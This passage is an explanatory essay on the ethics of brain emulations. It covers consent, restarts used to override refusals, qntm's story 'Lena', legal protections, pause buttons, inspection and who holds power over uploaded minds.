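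The donor could not know every risk they were agreeing to, because no one knows how later researchers will use the emulation. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the first donors with volunteers for the Human Genome Project, who could not withdraw their DNA from a public database. Feygin and colleagues suggest a long training period, like the one NASA gave its early astronauts, whose first year included about 570 hours of classes, so that people likely to regret the decision might drop out before the scan. They also worry that ethical rules could stop anyone from switching the emulation off if the donor changed their mind.

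They think the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of ethics for medical research, would arguably also cover research on the emulation. The declaration lets people withdraw from a study at any time. So even if the emulation inherits the donor's consent, it should also inherit the right to withdraw it, at least in research.

Restarts could make an emulation's right to refuse work worthless. If one copy refused, the operators could delete it and start another from a state saved before the refusal. They could also try different explanations on a thousand copies until they found an explanation that made the emulation agree. A refusal would protect the emulation only if the operators had to respect it for every copy started from the same saved state.

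### When an emulation works best on a lie

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, imagines such a search. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first runnable copy of a human brain, scanned in 2031 from a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo. In the story's later decades, people run enormous numbers of copies of him as workers. Most other uploads panic when they start, but Acevedo wakes up cheerful and willing to help because he believes he is taking part in exciting early research.

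His users discover by trial and error that he cooperates best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. If they give an earlier date, he becomes suspicious, because his simulated surroundings are too good for that date. If they say it is the 2040s or later, he asks awkward questions about what has happened in the world. They also tell him that the original Acevedo is alive and supports the research, since news of the original's death makes the copy withdrawn and less willing to work. In fact, the original had come to see the upload as the worst mistake of his life and had wanted every copy deleted.

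A hedonist might think that a copy with light work is doing quite well while the lie lasts. On the other two theories, the lie that his usefulness depends on leaves him badly off, because he wants to contribute to a project that ended decades ago and is wrong about almost everything that matters to him.

"Lena" is fiction, so it can only show how an emulation could be useful without living well, not how likely this is. But the story's users need only a saved copy, the power to restart it and a reason to keep trying. MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) links to a later piece in which qntm says that "Lena" isn't about uploading. One reader there remarks that an earlier discussion had barely touched on the story's relevance to the present day. The story still works as a thought experiment about uploading.

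The lie would be less useful to an adviser's clients, because a tax lawyer who believed it was 2033 would apply that year's tax law. Even in the story, users have to reveal the true year for some kinds of work, though they give a largely invented account of what has happened since. Clients who need current advice therefore have some reason to tell an emulation the truth, at least about the field it advises on.

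### When caring for an emulation pays

Clients also have a selfish reason to keep an adviser well, because distress tends to make people think less clearly. Depressed people often find it hard to concentrate and make decisions, and the isolated soldiers did worse on complex tasks. Even an owner who didn't care about an emulation's feelings might pay for a better room and regular visitors to get good plans from it.

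This reason has limits, because the owner has no cause to change anything if the mathematician is deeply lonely but still sends correct proofs. Restarts weaken the incentive further. Suppose an emulation in bad conditions thinks clearly for 20 subjective days and then starts to decline. An owner who restarts it every 15 days gets good advice indefinitely, even though each copy may be unhappy long before day 15.

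An owner's self-interest protects an emulation best when its recent memories are valuable. An adviser who has spent three subjective years learning a city's water system would be expensive to replace, so its owner would want to keep it well. An emulation that answers one short question and stops would have to rely on rules for protection instead.

### Legal protections

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* imagines a world in which emulations are legal persons and not the property of whoever owns the computer. It suggests several protections, but most of them would work less well for an isolated emulation:

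| Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Full information about its situation and how to contact people | An isolated emulation cannot check what it hears |
| A prepaid contract to run it until at least 100 years after the donor's birth | Ten calendar years at 365 times natural speed would be 3,650 subjective years, perhaps in a bad place |
| No major change to its surroundings without its consent | A room that was bad at the start can stay bad |
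| Its operators must stop running it if it asks | It might ask during a crisis that would have passed |
| Every copy has rights of its own | Nobody can protect a copy they don't know about |

The FAQ warns that without such laws, people might experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish them so that anyone with a computer could abuse them.

### Safeguards inside the system

A pause button would let an emulation escape distress without dying. It should work without human approval, because a fast emulation might otherwise wait many subjective hours for a response. But a deeply depressed emulation might not press it, and one with no output could not. The operators would also decide when to end the pause, so an emulation that feared never waking again might endure a lot of distress before using it.

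Regular checks could find problems that the emulation did not report. An inspector could ask about its mood, compare its answers with those of a fresh copy, and look at its simulated heart rate and sleep. The inspector should be independent and able to speak to it privately, since it might otherwise hide its distress to avoid deletion. A dishonest operator could still show the inspector a freshly started copy and hide the others, so the inspector would also need to see the computer's records.

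Developers could also emulate animals first, as Sandberg expects them to, and correct the worst mistakes, such as constant pain or hunger, before trying a human. This would transfer some of the suffering to animals. In Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg says, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." Animal emulations would also reveal much less about loneliness or boredom over years than about pain or hunger, because a mouse has different needs.

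He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain out of the model. This should be easier in software than in a body, where drugs have side effects. But the operators can also use pain to detect problems. An emulation that could not feel pain might still be frightened or desperate for company, and its operators might assume it was well because it didn't complain.

Bostrom proposes adapting the "three Rs" that govern animal experiments. Replacement would mean using an ordinary program whenever it could do the job, reduction would mean running fewer emulations, and refinement would mean giving them better conditions. Refinement can conflict with reduction, because finding out which missing factor makes an emulation depressed requires extra runs, some of which will probably go badly.

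### Who holds the power

Chomanski thinks that protecting emulations is mainly a matter of designing institutions. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would have a device in her body that lets a man called Balthasar change her personality or kill her at the press of a button. Accepting the offer would be permissible if everybody, including Balthasar, always acted justly, but not if everybody were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is acceptable to create somebody so vulnerable depends on what stops others from abusing their power.

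He concludes that many competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one. This fits his account of vulnerability, because an emulation that can get what it needs from several independent hosts depends less on any one of them. But an isolated emulation might not know about other hosts or have any way to pay them. Moving to a new computer also means copying the emulation, and the old host could secretly keep its copy. Competition might even make things worse if hosts competed for the clients who buy the advice rather than for the emulations who give it.

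None of these protections would help much if somebody could steal the emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation software openly would probably make the technology safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. Disconnecting an emulation's computer from every network would help protect it from thieves, but would also cut it off from its friends, other hosts and anyone it could ask for help, and leave it more dependent on its operators.
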